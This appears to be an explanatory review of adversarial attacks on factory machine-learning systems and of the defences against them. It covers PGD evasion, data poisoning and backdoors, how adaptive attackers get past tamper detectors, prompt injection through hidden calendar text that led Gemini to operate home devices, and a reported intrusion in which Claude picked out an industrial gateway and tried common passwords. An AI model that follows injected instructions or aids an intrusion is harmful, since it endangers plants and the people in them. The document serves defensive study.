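# Defending machine learning on production lines against adversarial attacks with shopfloor data, provenance records and explanations

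## How machine learning on a production line can be attacked

Machine learning models are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Factories use them to find defects in camera images, to predict when a machine will need servicing and to steer robots around people. According to 2022 UK government figures cited in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023), 68% of large companies and 15% of small ones had adopted at least one AI technology.

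An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates data or a model to make a machine learning system give wrong outputs. On a production line, this could put a cracked part in a customer's car or keep a robot running at full speed when a person steps in front of it. Extortionists, saboteurs and suppliers who want a bad batch accepted all have motives to attack. Defenders can train the model to withstand altered inputs and check its inputs against other records of the same part.

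### One part, from mould to scrap bin

One example is a plant that moulds plastic connector housings for cars, one every two seconds. While the machine fills the mould, sensors record the temperature of the molten plastic and the pressure in the cavity. The finished housing drops onto a conveyor and passes under a camera with a fixed lamp. A gateway, a small industrial computer that connects the machines to the plant network, collects the image and the readings and sends them to another computer, where the inspection model calculates a defect score. If the score is above a threshold, the controller that drives the machinery fires an air jet that blows the housing into the scrap bin. All of this is part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

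A second, slower loop updates the model. The plant stores each image with its readings, its score and the outcome. Inspectors label the borderline images "good" or "defective". Every few weeks an engineer retrains the model on the enlarged collection, because resins, moulds and lamps change and a model fitted to last year's parts gradually loses accuracy. Engineers call this gradual change drift. The new model file then goes to the line.

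An attacker could interfere almost anywhere along this route, but each point demands a different sort of access.

| Point on the line | What the attacker changes | Access it takes | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part or lighting | Adds a mark or sticker, shifts a lamp | Physical presence, or a job at a supplier | Evasion, or the trigger for a backdoor |
| Camera or sensor | Swaps the device or its firmware | Hands on the device or its maintenance port | Evasion |
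| Gateway | Replaces images or readings in transit | A foothold on the OT network | Evasion |
| Model file | Edits or swaps the model | Write access to the line computer or the model store | Backdoor |
| Controller | Overrides the accept or reject signal | Access to the controller's program | Conventional intrusion |
| Stored data and labels | Adds images, alters readings, flips labels | A database or labelling account, or influence over what the sensors record | Poisoning, backdoor |
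| Training code or bought-in model | Inserts hidden behaviour | A position in the software supply chain | Backdoor |

An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can keep the air jet shut without fooling the model, but the logs will then show a housing that the model scored as defective and the line shipped anyway. If the attacker fools the model instead, the score, the controller's action and the stored record all agree. Many people who cannot log in to a controller still handle parts or training images as part of their job.

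### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The standard vocabulary comes from the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. An evasion attack alters the input of a model already in use so that the model gives the wrong output. NIST calls the altered input an adversarial example. It stays close to the original by some measure of distance, but the model puts it in a class that the attacker prefers. For example, adding a faint pattern to the image of a defective part could make the model classify the part as "good".

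A poisoning attack corrupts training data or labels so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Some poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because it changes the model's answer on only a few samples the attacker chooses. The simplest method is to flip labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the training examples but someone else labels them. A supplier is in roughly this position when images of its parts end up in the plant's image store.

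Operators often use fresh operating data to retrain the detectors that monitor industrial control systems, so that the detectors keep up with drift. NIST describes how an attacker can exploit this retraining by imitating the signals of a corrupted sensor while the plant is collecting the data. The retrained detector then treats those signals as normal and misses the real attack later.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. On the housing line, the trigger might be a blue dot that means "accept". The model would still pass every acceptance test, because no test image has a blue dot. According to NIST, backdoor attacks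 are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. An attacker who can edit the model directly can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data.

These terms don't cover unintentional failures. A lamp that dims over a year, a smear on the lens or an inspector who mislabels images at the end of a night shift can cause the same wrong decision as an attack, and a single image may not be enough to tell which it was. Brintrup and colleagues list similar failures, such as models that nobody retrained and mistaken maintenance predictions that trigger unnecessary repairs. An attack differs from a fault in intent, so investigators have to look for traces of a person's actions as well as bad outputs.

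In a conventional intrusion, the attacker targets a password, a server or a controller, and the presence of a model is incidental. Ransomware that halts the line is the familiar example. The categories can overlap, since an intruder who breaks into the gateway to feed the model false images carries out an intrusion and then an evasion attack.

### How an attacker computes an altered image

Let *x* be the image of a cracked housing, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attacker leaves the model alone and raises the loss by adding a change δ to the image:

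max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest such change the attacker is assumed to make. Brightness in an ordinary greyscale image runs from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, the attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 levels, which is hard to see on a dull grey surface.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used way to search for such a change. The attacker works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. This is the gradient. They move each pixel one small step in the harmful direction, pull back any pixel that has gone outside the budget, and repeat:

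xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₜ), y ) ) )

Here α is the step size and Π projects the result back onto the set of images within ε of the original. With steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8, a pixel that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit after four steps. Despite the word "descent" in PGD's name, the formula increases the model's loss. NIST describes PGD as minimising a loss, but it means a loss defined from the attacker's side. When the model can only accept or reject, the two descriptions are equivalent.

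Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model, which researchers call white-box access. Attackers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box access) can still find adversarial inputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. They can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered images against the real target. Outsiders can't readily query a closed production line, so a query attack requires either access to the network or enough time to run hundreds of parts past the camera. The substitute route looks easier where a plant has bought a stock inspection product that the attacker can also buy.

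This form of PGD also requires the attacker to change pixels in the image after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the model. An attacker who can only touch the part needs a mark that still fools the model when photographed. This is feasible in at least some settings, as Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs.

### False sensor readings

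The melt temperature and cavity pressure need a threat model of their own. Entso Veliou and colleagues give one in a chapter of the book that Soldatos and Kyriazis edited in 2021, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*. Each sensor produces a sequence of readings over time. The attacker replaces a reading *v* with a false one, *v′*, and tries to make the distortion as large as possible while keeping it under a limit, here written *d*:

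max |v − v′|, subject to |v − v′| < d

The attacker chooses how far to change a reading, presumably stopping short of the point where somebody would notice. If an alarm trips when cavity pressure is 10 bar from normal, the attacker might move the reading by 9 bar.

Taken literally, the formula describes a crude attacker whose best strategy is always to push every reading almost to the limit, whether or not that changes any decision, because the formula does not include the model. Veliou and colleagues separately add that the attacker also wants the largest possible gap between the model's output and the correct one. The two aims can conflict, since a small shift in one sensor's reading may change a decision that a large shift in another's would not.

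The formula also treats each reading separately, but on a real machine the readings constrain one another. A colder melt, for example, flows less easily, which changes the pressure. NIST reports a similar difficulty in network security, where two studies found that attacks designed for images produced examples that could not occur in constrained data. Anyone falsifying a moulding machine's data has to keep the readings physically consistent or risk being detected.

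### How a factory differs from the web

Much of the research on evasion uses the sort of photographs that people post online, whereas a factory's lighting and camera position are fixed. Normal images therefore vary little, which makes an odd one easier for the defender to spot. The fixed conditions also help the attacker, because a sticker meant to fool the model only has to work from one angle under one lamp.

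Defects are rare, so an attacker can poison the training data by altering fewer images. If a plant has only 50 training images of a certain crack, altering five corrupts a tenth of them. Rarity also makes testing harder, because a handful of examples is too few to estimate reliably how often the model misses that crack.

Industrial machines often stay in service for decades, and many older ones send their readings with no cryptographic proof of origin. Plants can rarely replace them just for the sake of the inspection model. Stopping the line is also expensive, so a plant will soon abandon a detector that often raises false alarms. The line makes one housing every two seconds, or 43,200 a day, so a false alarm rate (the share of unattacked inputs that a detector wrongly flags) of 0.1% would produce about 43 false alarms a day. Many academic detectors have false alarm rates far higher than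 a plant manager would accept.

If an attack makes the model accept a defective part, the part goes to a customer, and the defect may not be visible from outside. Veliou and colleagues cite work on 3D printing in which a hidden void changed a part's weight and stiffness. If the attack makes the model reject good parts, they are scrapped, and enough rejections will stop the line or lead staff to switch the model off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that an attacker could train a model on a plant's own data and use it to generate fake readings, causing the control system to adjust itself in ways that damage the equipment or the goods.

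Attacks on machine learning around robots can injure people. The safety standard ISO 10218 sets requirements for protective stops and for the robot's speed and force when people are in its workspace. These safeguards work best when they do not depend on the model under attack. If the robot slows down only when a camera model detects a person, an evasion attack on that model also removes the protection.

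### The record of real attacks

*ATLAS* (2020) is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. Its July 2026 release contained 68 case studies, of which 18 were incidents and 50 were exercises by researchers or companies' own testers. None involved an attack on a machine learning model on a production line.

Such an attack may still have happened. A plant that ships a bad batch may never suspect its inspection model, and if it does, it has little reason to say so publicly. The catalogue's recent growth has also been mostly in other areas. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases, with wider coverage of language models and agents.

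Several entries describe techniques that worked elsewhere and could form part of an attack on a factory. Two people in China used a virtual camera application to feed generated video to a tax office's face recognition service, and collected $77 million through false invoices. An attacker at the gateway would do much the same with a stored image of a good housing. Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 exposed private registries for container images, the packages in which companies ship software. About 70% of the registries allowed strangers to write to them, and together the registries held over 1,000 AI models. Because this was an exercise, it shows that attackers could tamper with models there, but doesn't show that anyone had done so.

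Attackers outside the laboratory tend to use simple tricks. Norton researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. NIST notes that the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use optimisation. MITRE adds that the altered logos got past the model that checks for brand imitation, but other parts of the system still caught the sites. A factory defence that handles only optimised attacks such as PGD could therefore miss simpler ones.

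The public evidence of attacks on factory models is experimental, including poisoning experiments on steel inspection and evasion experiments on Philips inspection images. Industrial incident reports instead describe intrusions into operational technology (OT). In 2015, attackers on Ukraine's power grid used malware, phishing and denial of service to cut off about 225,000 customers. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) records attempted attacks at the end of 2025 on Polish heat and power plants and on a system for managing renewable energy, none of which caused a blackout. There is no sign that a machine learning model was the target in any of these incidents.

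AI does appear in one recent case, but as the attacker's tool. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at a utility, investigated by the industrial security firm Dragos. The intruder was looking for data to steal when Anthropic's Claude model identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target. When told to attack it, the model tried common passwords and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw what was behind the gateway. Still, the model had recognised which machine mattered, a skill that many intruders lack.

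### Instructions hidden in data

Newer systems can also be attacked through text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An agent is a program built around a language model that can also take actions, such as opening a maintenance order or changing a setting. Both may treat text in their input as an instruction, so an attacker can write instructions into a supplier's document, a maintenance ticket or a label on the part. The attacker needs no gradient, and the budget ε does not apply because the text can be in plain view.

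Smart Industry's *Attack chain glue* reports that manufacturers are starting to pilot agents widely, and cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three in four companies planned to deploy them within two years. The relevant attack demonstrations come from offices and homes. In one exercise in MITRE's catalogue, researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and Google's Gemini assistant then operated the windows, boiler and lights of a connected home. An agent with access to machine settings would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, with worse consequences.

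### Three kinds of evidence, and the STAR project

Suppose the model accepts a housing that it should have rejected. Shopfloor data, meaning the images, sensor readings, machine settings and quality results from the line, may contradict the verdict. For example, the image may show a perfect part when the cavity pressure was too low to have filled the mould. Provenance records, which are metadata on where data or a model came from, who or what changed it, and when, may show that the image never came from the camera or that the model file changed overnight. An explanation, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the model's decision, may highlight a blank corner of the image where no defect could be. Each can mislead, and a capable attacker may be able to falsify any one of them.

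The EU project STAR (Safe and Trusted Human Centric Artificial Intelligence in Future Manufacturing Lines) worked on shopfloor data, provenance records and explanations from 2021 to the end of 2023, and designed a system to combine them. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the EU's public record of research projects, lists eight objectives. Besides security, they include explainable AI, digital models of workers and legal guidelines. Under the security objective, the partners built a testbed to measure how attacks affect neural networks, a blockchain infrastructure for sharing factory data and a tool for assessing risk.

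CORDIS's *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI* describes STAR's three pilots. At a Philips factory in the Netherlands, an inspection system referred uncertain cases to people and learned from their answers. At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), robots trained in simulation moved around human co-workers inside changing safety zones, with no collisions observed. The third pilot, at the Portuguese car-parts maker IBER-OLEFF, was called "AI security", but the published account describes explanations that helped operators of an air-vent line understand how automation handles changing orders, and mentions no attack.

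## Detecting altered inspection images

A plant can look for attacks in the image itself by placing an extra model, a tamper detector, in front of the inspection model. The detector checks only whether someone has altered the image. If the image passes, the inspection model checks whether the part is good. If the image fails, the plant can pull the part off the line for a person to inspect.

Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, proposed this two-layer design as part of STAR and tested a tamper detector on images from the Philips factory. The design leaves the inspection model unchanged, so a plant can add a detector to a purchased product it cannot retrain. The detector has to run after the last point where an attacker could alter the image, since a detector inside the camera would miss a change made at the gateway. The detector is also a machine learning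 model, with its own errors and weaknesses.

### The Philips shaver study

The dataset held 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part that touches or nearly touches the user's skin. Some were originals, and the researchers had altered the others with PGD, the gradient method described earlier. They then reduced each image to one of three kinds of features. An embedding is a list of numbers summarising what the image shows, which a neural network (here ResNet-18, already trained on other pictures) computes just before its final layer. A histogram counts how many pixels have each of the 256 grey levels. The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) is a standard score of how alike two images are, here each image and a plain white one. The researchers calculated each kind of feature for the whole image and for two strips 40 pixels wide, one running from top to bottom and one covering only the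 middle.

Two of the models they tried were supervised, meaning that they learned from images labelled "attacked" or "not attacked". These were logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. K-means, the unsupervised alternative, sorts images into two groups by similarity. The researchers trained each model on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and rotated until every image had served as a test. They scored the results with

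2 · | 0.5 − AUC |

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a result of 0, and perfect separation gives 1. K-means scored 1.0000 with every feature on every version of the images. Neither supervised model ever scored above 0.023.

After encouraging results with k-means, the researchers tried DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It forms a group wherever at least ten images lie within a set distance of one another (0.3 here) and leaves isolated images unassigned as "noise". The researchers evaluated the groups mainly with the V-measure, which is 1 when the groups match the true classes exactly.

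| Feature | Whole image | Full-height strip | Central strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.996 (2 groups, 1 unassigned) | 1.000 (2 groups, 0 unassigned) | 0.996 (2 groups, 1 unassigned) |
| Histogram | 0.855 (1 group, 621 unassigned) | 0.929 (1 group, 603 unassigned) | 0.915 (1 group, 606 unassigned) |
| Embedding | 0.192 (3 groups, 1,010 unassigned) | 0.474 (1 group, 794 unassigned) | 0.348 (1 group, 887 unassigned) |

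With SSIM, DBSCAN recovered the two classes almost perfectly. Rožanec and colleagues seem too harsh in counting the histograms as a failure because DBSCAN found only one group. The V-measures could be that high only if the single group held nearly all of one class and the unassigned images were nearly all of the other. If the group was the clean class, a plant could detect altered images fairly well by treating every unassigned image as suspicious.

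The embeddings failed, perhaps because the radius of 0.3 was too small. A full ResNet-18 embedding has 512 numbers, and two embeddings can easily differ by more than 0.3 even when the images look much the same. Most images would then have no neighbours within the radius. K-means split the classes perfectly using embeddings, so they probably contained the information needed to tell the classes apart.

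### Why comparing with a white image works

It seems odd to detect tampering by comparing a shaver part with a blank white image. The formula for SSIM explains it. For an image *x* and a reference *r*, the standard definition is

SSIM(x, r) = [ (2μₓμᵣ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁) ] × [ (2σₓᵣ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂) ]

Here μ is mean brightness, σ² is the variance (how much the pixels differ from their mean) and σₓᵣ is the covariance, which measures whether the two images get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. For brightness from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. Software normally computes a score for each of many small windows and averages the scores.

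Every pixel in a white image is 255. Its variance is therefore zero, and so is its covariance with any other image, because a constant can't rise and fall with anything. The formula shrinks to

SSIM(x, white) = [ (510μ + c₁) / (μ² + 255² + c₁) ] × [ c₂ / (σ² + c₂) ]

The left fraction depends only on local brightness and the right one only on local variance. So despite its name, the feature now measures how bright and rough the surface is rather than any similarity of structure.

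PGD makes a smooth surface rough. With a budget of 8, it can leave many pixels 8 levels too bright or too dark. If about half go each way and the pattern is unrelated to the surface, the variance rises by up to 8² = 64. For a patch of grey plastic with mean brightness 128 and variance 4, the right-hand fraction is 58.5 / 62.5, or 0.94, before the attack. If the variance rises by the full 64, the fraction drops to 58.5 / 126.5, or 0.46. The complete score falls from 0.75 to 0.37, so a simple cut-off separates the original patch from the attacked one.

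On a surface that is already rough, the same attack barely changes the right-hand fraction. For brushed metal with a variance of 1,600, the fraction is 0.035 before the attack and 0.034 after it. The method suits plain, evenly lit parts, which many inspection lines have.

Weak attacks are harder to find even on smooth plastic. An attack with a budget of 2 lowers the score of the grey patch only from 0.75 to about 0.71, almost the same effect as a lamp dimming by 10%. A sticker covering 1% of the image can move the average by no more than 0.01. Some attacks add no roughness. An attacker who bends the image slightly shifts pixels instead of brightening or darkening them, which changes brightness and variance very little. If the attacker at the gateway sends a stored picture of a good housing, its score is ordinary because the image is genuine. A large scratched area also raises the variance,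 so a defect can look like an attack.

### Problems with the Philips result

Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between attacked and original images was "evident to the human eye". They do not give the perturbation budget, but if they fed SSIM to DBSCAN unscaled, a radius of 0.3 could have produced two groups only if a gap of more than 0.3 separated them. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a very heavy alteration. Detecting it is still useful, because nobody watches every image on a line that makes a part every two seconds. But an attacker would presumably start with something subtler, and the researchers leave open whether SSIM would detect a fainter trace. They also tested only PGD, so the study provides no evidence on stickers, swapped images or other ways of computing a perturbation.

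The supervised results are stranger. SSIM normally gives one number per image, and k-means can split the classes perfectly on that number only if a cut-off separates all the attacked images from the rest. Logistic regression on the same number should then score 1, whether attacked images have the higher or lower values. The published scores for logistic regression on SSIM are all below 0.02, and the paper doesn't explain why. An error in the labels or the scoring of the supervised runs would explain them, and seems more likely than anything about the images. Until somebody repeats the experiment, those scores shouldn't count as evidence that supervised detectors don't work.

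The researchers think clustering could catch new attacks because it needs no labelled ones. Their k-means runs don't quite show this, because the researchers used the labels to choose which features to keep (about 33 from the longer lists). The mix of images also made detection easier. The DBSCAN results suggest that about half were attacked, whereas on a real line one in ten thousand might be, and it would show up as an isolated point, not as part of a group. If roughly 600 images were clean, finding no false alarms among them would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.5%, or 216 a day on the housing line.

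### Other ways to spot an altered image

Other detectors look at how the inspection model responds to the image and not just at its pixels. One approach measures distance in feature space. The plant runs its training images through the inspection model and stores the values from the last hidden layer, where the network has condensed each image into the properties it uses to decide. When a new image arrives and the model calls it "good", the detector checks whether its values lie near those of the stored good parts. One version, kernel density estimation, computes

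K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / w² )

where *h* gives the hidden-layer values, *s* runs over the *n* stored images of the predicted class and *w* sets how quickly the influence of each one fades. A low value means that the image has few neighbours, and the detector flags it. A related version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new image is from the centre of its class and allows for how widely the class normally spreads.

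Attacked images don't always land in empty regions. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested kernel density estimation on two standard image collections. The method detected attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacked image scored as more typical than its original 80% of the time.

Another approach is to change the image slightly and check whether the model's prediction changes. An adversarial pattern often depends on exact pixel values, so smoothing may destroy it while leaving the part recognisable. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu and colleagues (2017) ran the model on the original image and on "squeezed" copies, which were smoothed or reduced to fewer brightness levels. They scored each copy by adding up the differences between its class probabilities and those of the original, from 0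 (identical) to 2 (completely different), and kept the highest score. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% exceeded it. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. False alarm rates on held-out images were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%.

The detector did worse than those averages against two attacks, a weakness that matters for factories. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful attacks made with FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD, and 55% of those made with the basic iterative method, which works much like PGD. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than smoothing can undo.

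A later STAR experiment on baby soothers fits this explanation. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, used PGD, FGSM and DeepFool to attack an inspection model, and each attack cut its accuracy from 93–98% to below 30%. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Squeezing, smoothing or JPEG compression restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool but failed against FGSM and PGD. The researchers used these steps to clean images, not to detect attacks, but a detector that compares the model's answers before and after smoothing would have little evidence of an attack if both answers were wrong in the same way. The researchers found no clear rule for which defence stops which attack. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, review a much larger literature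 and also conclude that each defence suits particular attacks and none stops them all.

A third way to detect altered images is to reconstruct them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal images learns to rebuild them well and other images badly. The detector in *MagNet* (2017) measures the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy and flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. The plant uses clean images to set the threshold for a false alarm rate it can accept. Since a small perturbation may hardly affect the reconstruction error, the detector also compares the classifier's outputs on the image and the copy. If an image passes both checks, the classifier uses the rebuilt copy, because rebuilding may remove perturbations the detector missed.

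Training an autoencoder only on normal images suits a factory, which has plenty of them and very few attacks to learn from. But many plants already use reconstruction error to find defects, for the same reason, and an autoencoder trained only on images of good parts will flag a cracked housing whether or not anybody has attacked the image. To detect only tampering, the autoencoder must also be trained on images of real defects, which are scarce.

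Xu and colleagues compared *MagNet* and squeezing at equal false alarm rates. On MNIST, whose digits are much easier to model than photographs, *MagNet* caught 92% of adversarial images and squeezing caught 69%, at a false alarm rate of 0.40%. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.28%, squeezing caught 61% and *MagNet* 50%. Even a rate of 0.40% would mean 173 false alarms a day on the housing line.

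### Attackers who know about the detector

In most of these experiments the attacker did not know about the detector. An adaptive attacker does, and designs the attack to pass it. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Their general approach is to alter the image so that the classifier gets it wrong while the detector's score stays in the normal range. If the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the detector's score, the kind of gradient search used to fool the classifier can pursue both goals at once.

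Attackers can evade a detector because it usually reduces an image to a few numbers, while they can adjust many thousands of pixels. Measuring an image's structural similarity (SSIM) to a white image is an extreme case, since it keeps only brightness and variance. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors working directly on pixel values were "too simple to succeed" against strong attacks. Blurring stopped 80% of the weaker attacks when the attacker didn't expect it, but an attacker who accounted for it didn't need to change the image any more than before. In its own 2017 evaluation, *MagNet* also became less accurate when the attacker knew its parameters.

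Keeping the trained detector secret offers limited protection. In a further test, the attackers knew the type of detector but had no access to the trained version, so they attacked a substitute built from separate data. For kernel density estimation on MNIST, 5% of the training data was enough to build a working substitute.

Defenders have three main responses, and the first is to make the attack harder. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) showed that an adaptive attacker could get past feature squeezing by finding images that the model classifies the same way before and after squeezing. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack against a detector with a much lower threshold. It succeeded 68% of the time when the attacker could alter pixels without limit, but only 1% of the time when the change was capped at 30% of the brightness range. They ran this test only on MNIST, a dataset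 of handwritten digits, and Carlini and Wagner warn that defences that work on digits often fail on photographs.

A detector can also pick its settings at random for each image, so that an attacker can't tailor the image to them. Xu and colleagues cut the success rate of the unlimited attack from 68% to 17% by randomising one setting, but the rate rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for several settings at once. *MagNet* similarly picks at random from a collection of autoencoders. The most resistant of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested also relied on randomness. To fool it on CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

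The third reply is to train the detector against adaptive attacks from the start, but there is a theoretical reason not to expect too much from this. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, cite a 2022 paper in which Florian Tramèr argues that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them. Suppose a detector accepts all clean images and catches every misclassified image within a distance ε of a clean one. If an attacker changes a clean image by up to ε/2, we can search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the clean original is in range. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so its label must be right, or the detector would have caught it. A perfect detector would therefore give a classifier that withstands attacks half as large, though the search would take far too long to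 run in practice. Since nobody knows how to build such a classifier for ordinary photographs, claims of a near-perfect detector deserve suspicion.

The newest measurements agree with the theory. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four established kinds of detector on three photographic datasets, tailoring each attack to the detector's own score and changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. Two of the detectors relied on the classifier's confidence or a related output score, one on Mahalanobis distance and one on hidden-layer activity. Between 97% and 100% of successful attacks got past them.

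Their own detector did better. It uses a verifier, a copy of the classifier that is further trained on images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier predicts. Between 51% and 58% of attacks still got through. Without training on these adaptive attacks, 99.8% got through on CIFAR-10. The false alarm rate was just over 5%, which would stop more than 2,000 parts a day on the housing line. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier caught only 22% to 29% of attacks.

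The verifier was also trained against only one kind of attack, which limited the largest change to any pixel, but a factory can't control which limit an attacker uses. When the researchers instead limited the total change across the image, so that an attacker could alter some pixels a lot and others hardly at all, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third.

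A month earlier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) had tried a richer set of clues in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They recorded how a model that matches images to text scored each image against 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, scenes and so on. They repeated this after slightly shifting, blurring or adjusting the contrast of the image, and trained a small detector on 43 numbers summarising the responses. Of the additions they tested one at a time, stability under these small changes helped most, which suggests that the idea behind feature squeezing is still useful.

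Against attacks that ignored the detector, the AUC was 91% to 99.9%. Against attacks that took it into account, the average fell to 79% on one dataset and 84% on another, while detectors based on distance in feature space scored 65% to 75%. With an AUC of about 80%, the verifier in the November paper caught fewer than half of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attacks also sharply weakened reconstruction-based detectors of AI-generated pictures.

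None of the adaptive tests used inspection images, which vary less than ordinary photographs, so a detector tuned to one line might do better than these figures suggest. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the housing line allows two seconds per part and the October detector needed about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, or 13 without the shifted and blurred copies. A line computer would be slower, but on many lines like this one it should still be fast enough to run the full check.

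## Making inspection models harder to fool

Even if a tamper detector catches every altered image, people still have to inspect the parts it flags. An attacker can therefore stop production by altering every image, without fooling the inspection model. A robust model avoids this problem because it still judges the parts correctly under attack.

A plant has reason to want both a robust model and a way to detect attacks. A robust model can keep rejecting cracked housings for weeks while an intruder tampers with images at the gateway, and without detection, nothing will alert the plant to the intruder.

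### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call it the most successful defence that rests on experiments and not on a proof. It solves one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

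The inner problem is the attack described earlier, which looks for the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss L the most. The outer problem adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the average (E) of that worst-case loss over the training images.

Training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. Given an image of a cracked housing, the computer runs perhaps ten steps of PGD against the current model to produce an altered image that the model is likely to accept. The label stays "defective", and the computer adjusts the weights so that the model rejects the altered image too. The next round attacks the updated model, so training targets the weaknesses that remain.

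Each of those ten steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. A two-hour job would take about 22 hours, and a plant that retrains every few weeks would have this delay each time. The finished model runs at its usual speed.

Training on attacked images also lowers accuracy on clean ones. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, trained the same defect detector with and without attacked images. Its average AUC on clean images from ten datasets was 84.1% when trained with attacked images and 90.7% when trained without them. Some loss is unavoidable if the attack budget is too large for the defects. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can erase a scratch that is 6 levels darker than its surroundings, so a model that learns to resist such attacks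 has to stop relying on differences that faint.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that a failed attack on such a model shows only that this particular attack failed. Some defences look strong because they spoil the attacker's gradient without improving the model's decisions, an effect called gradient masking. In defensive distillation, a network learns from the softened probabilities of another network. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, this cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner later broke the defence with an attack that worked around the tiny gradients. Gradient masking is the main reason to distrust a robustness score that comes only from standard attacks.

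### Cleaning the image before inspection

Input purification tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the model. The output becomes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the cleaning step and *f* is the model. The smoothing and JPEG compression in the STAR soother experiment were simple purifiers, and so was the autoencoder in *MagNet* when it passed its rebuilt copy to the classifier. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. The purifier adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean image.

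Like a tamper detector, a purifier works with a bought-in model, but it can also remove real defects. If it was trained mostly on images of good housings, it may rebuild the image of a cracked one without the crack, and the inspection model will then accept the part even without an attack. Any test of a purifier on an inspection line therefore has to include real defects, especially faint ones.

An adaptive attacker treats the purifier as one more layer of the model and computes gradients through it. Some cleaning steps, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. For these, the attacker can use the real step to calculate the model's output and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. If the purifier makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

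### Randomised smoothing

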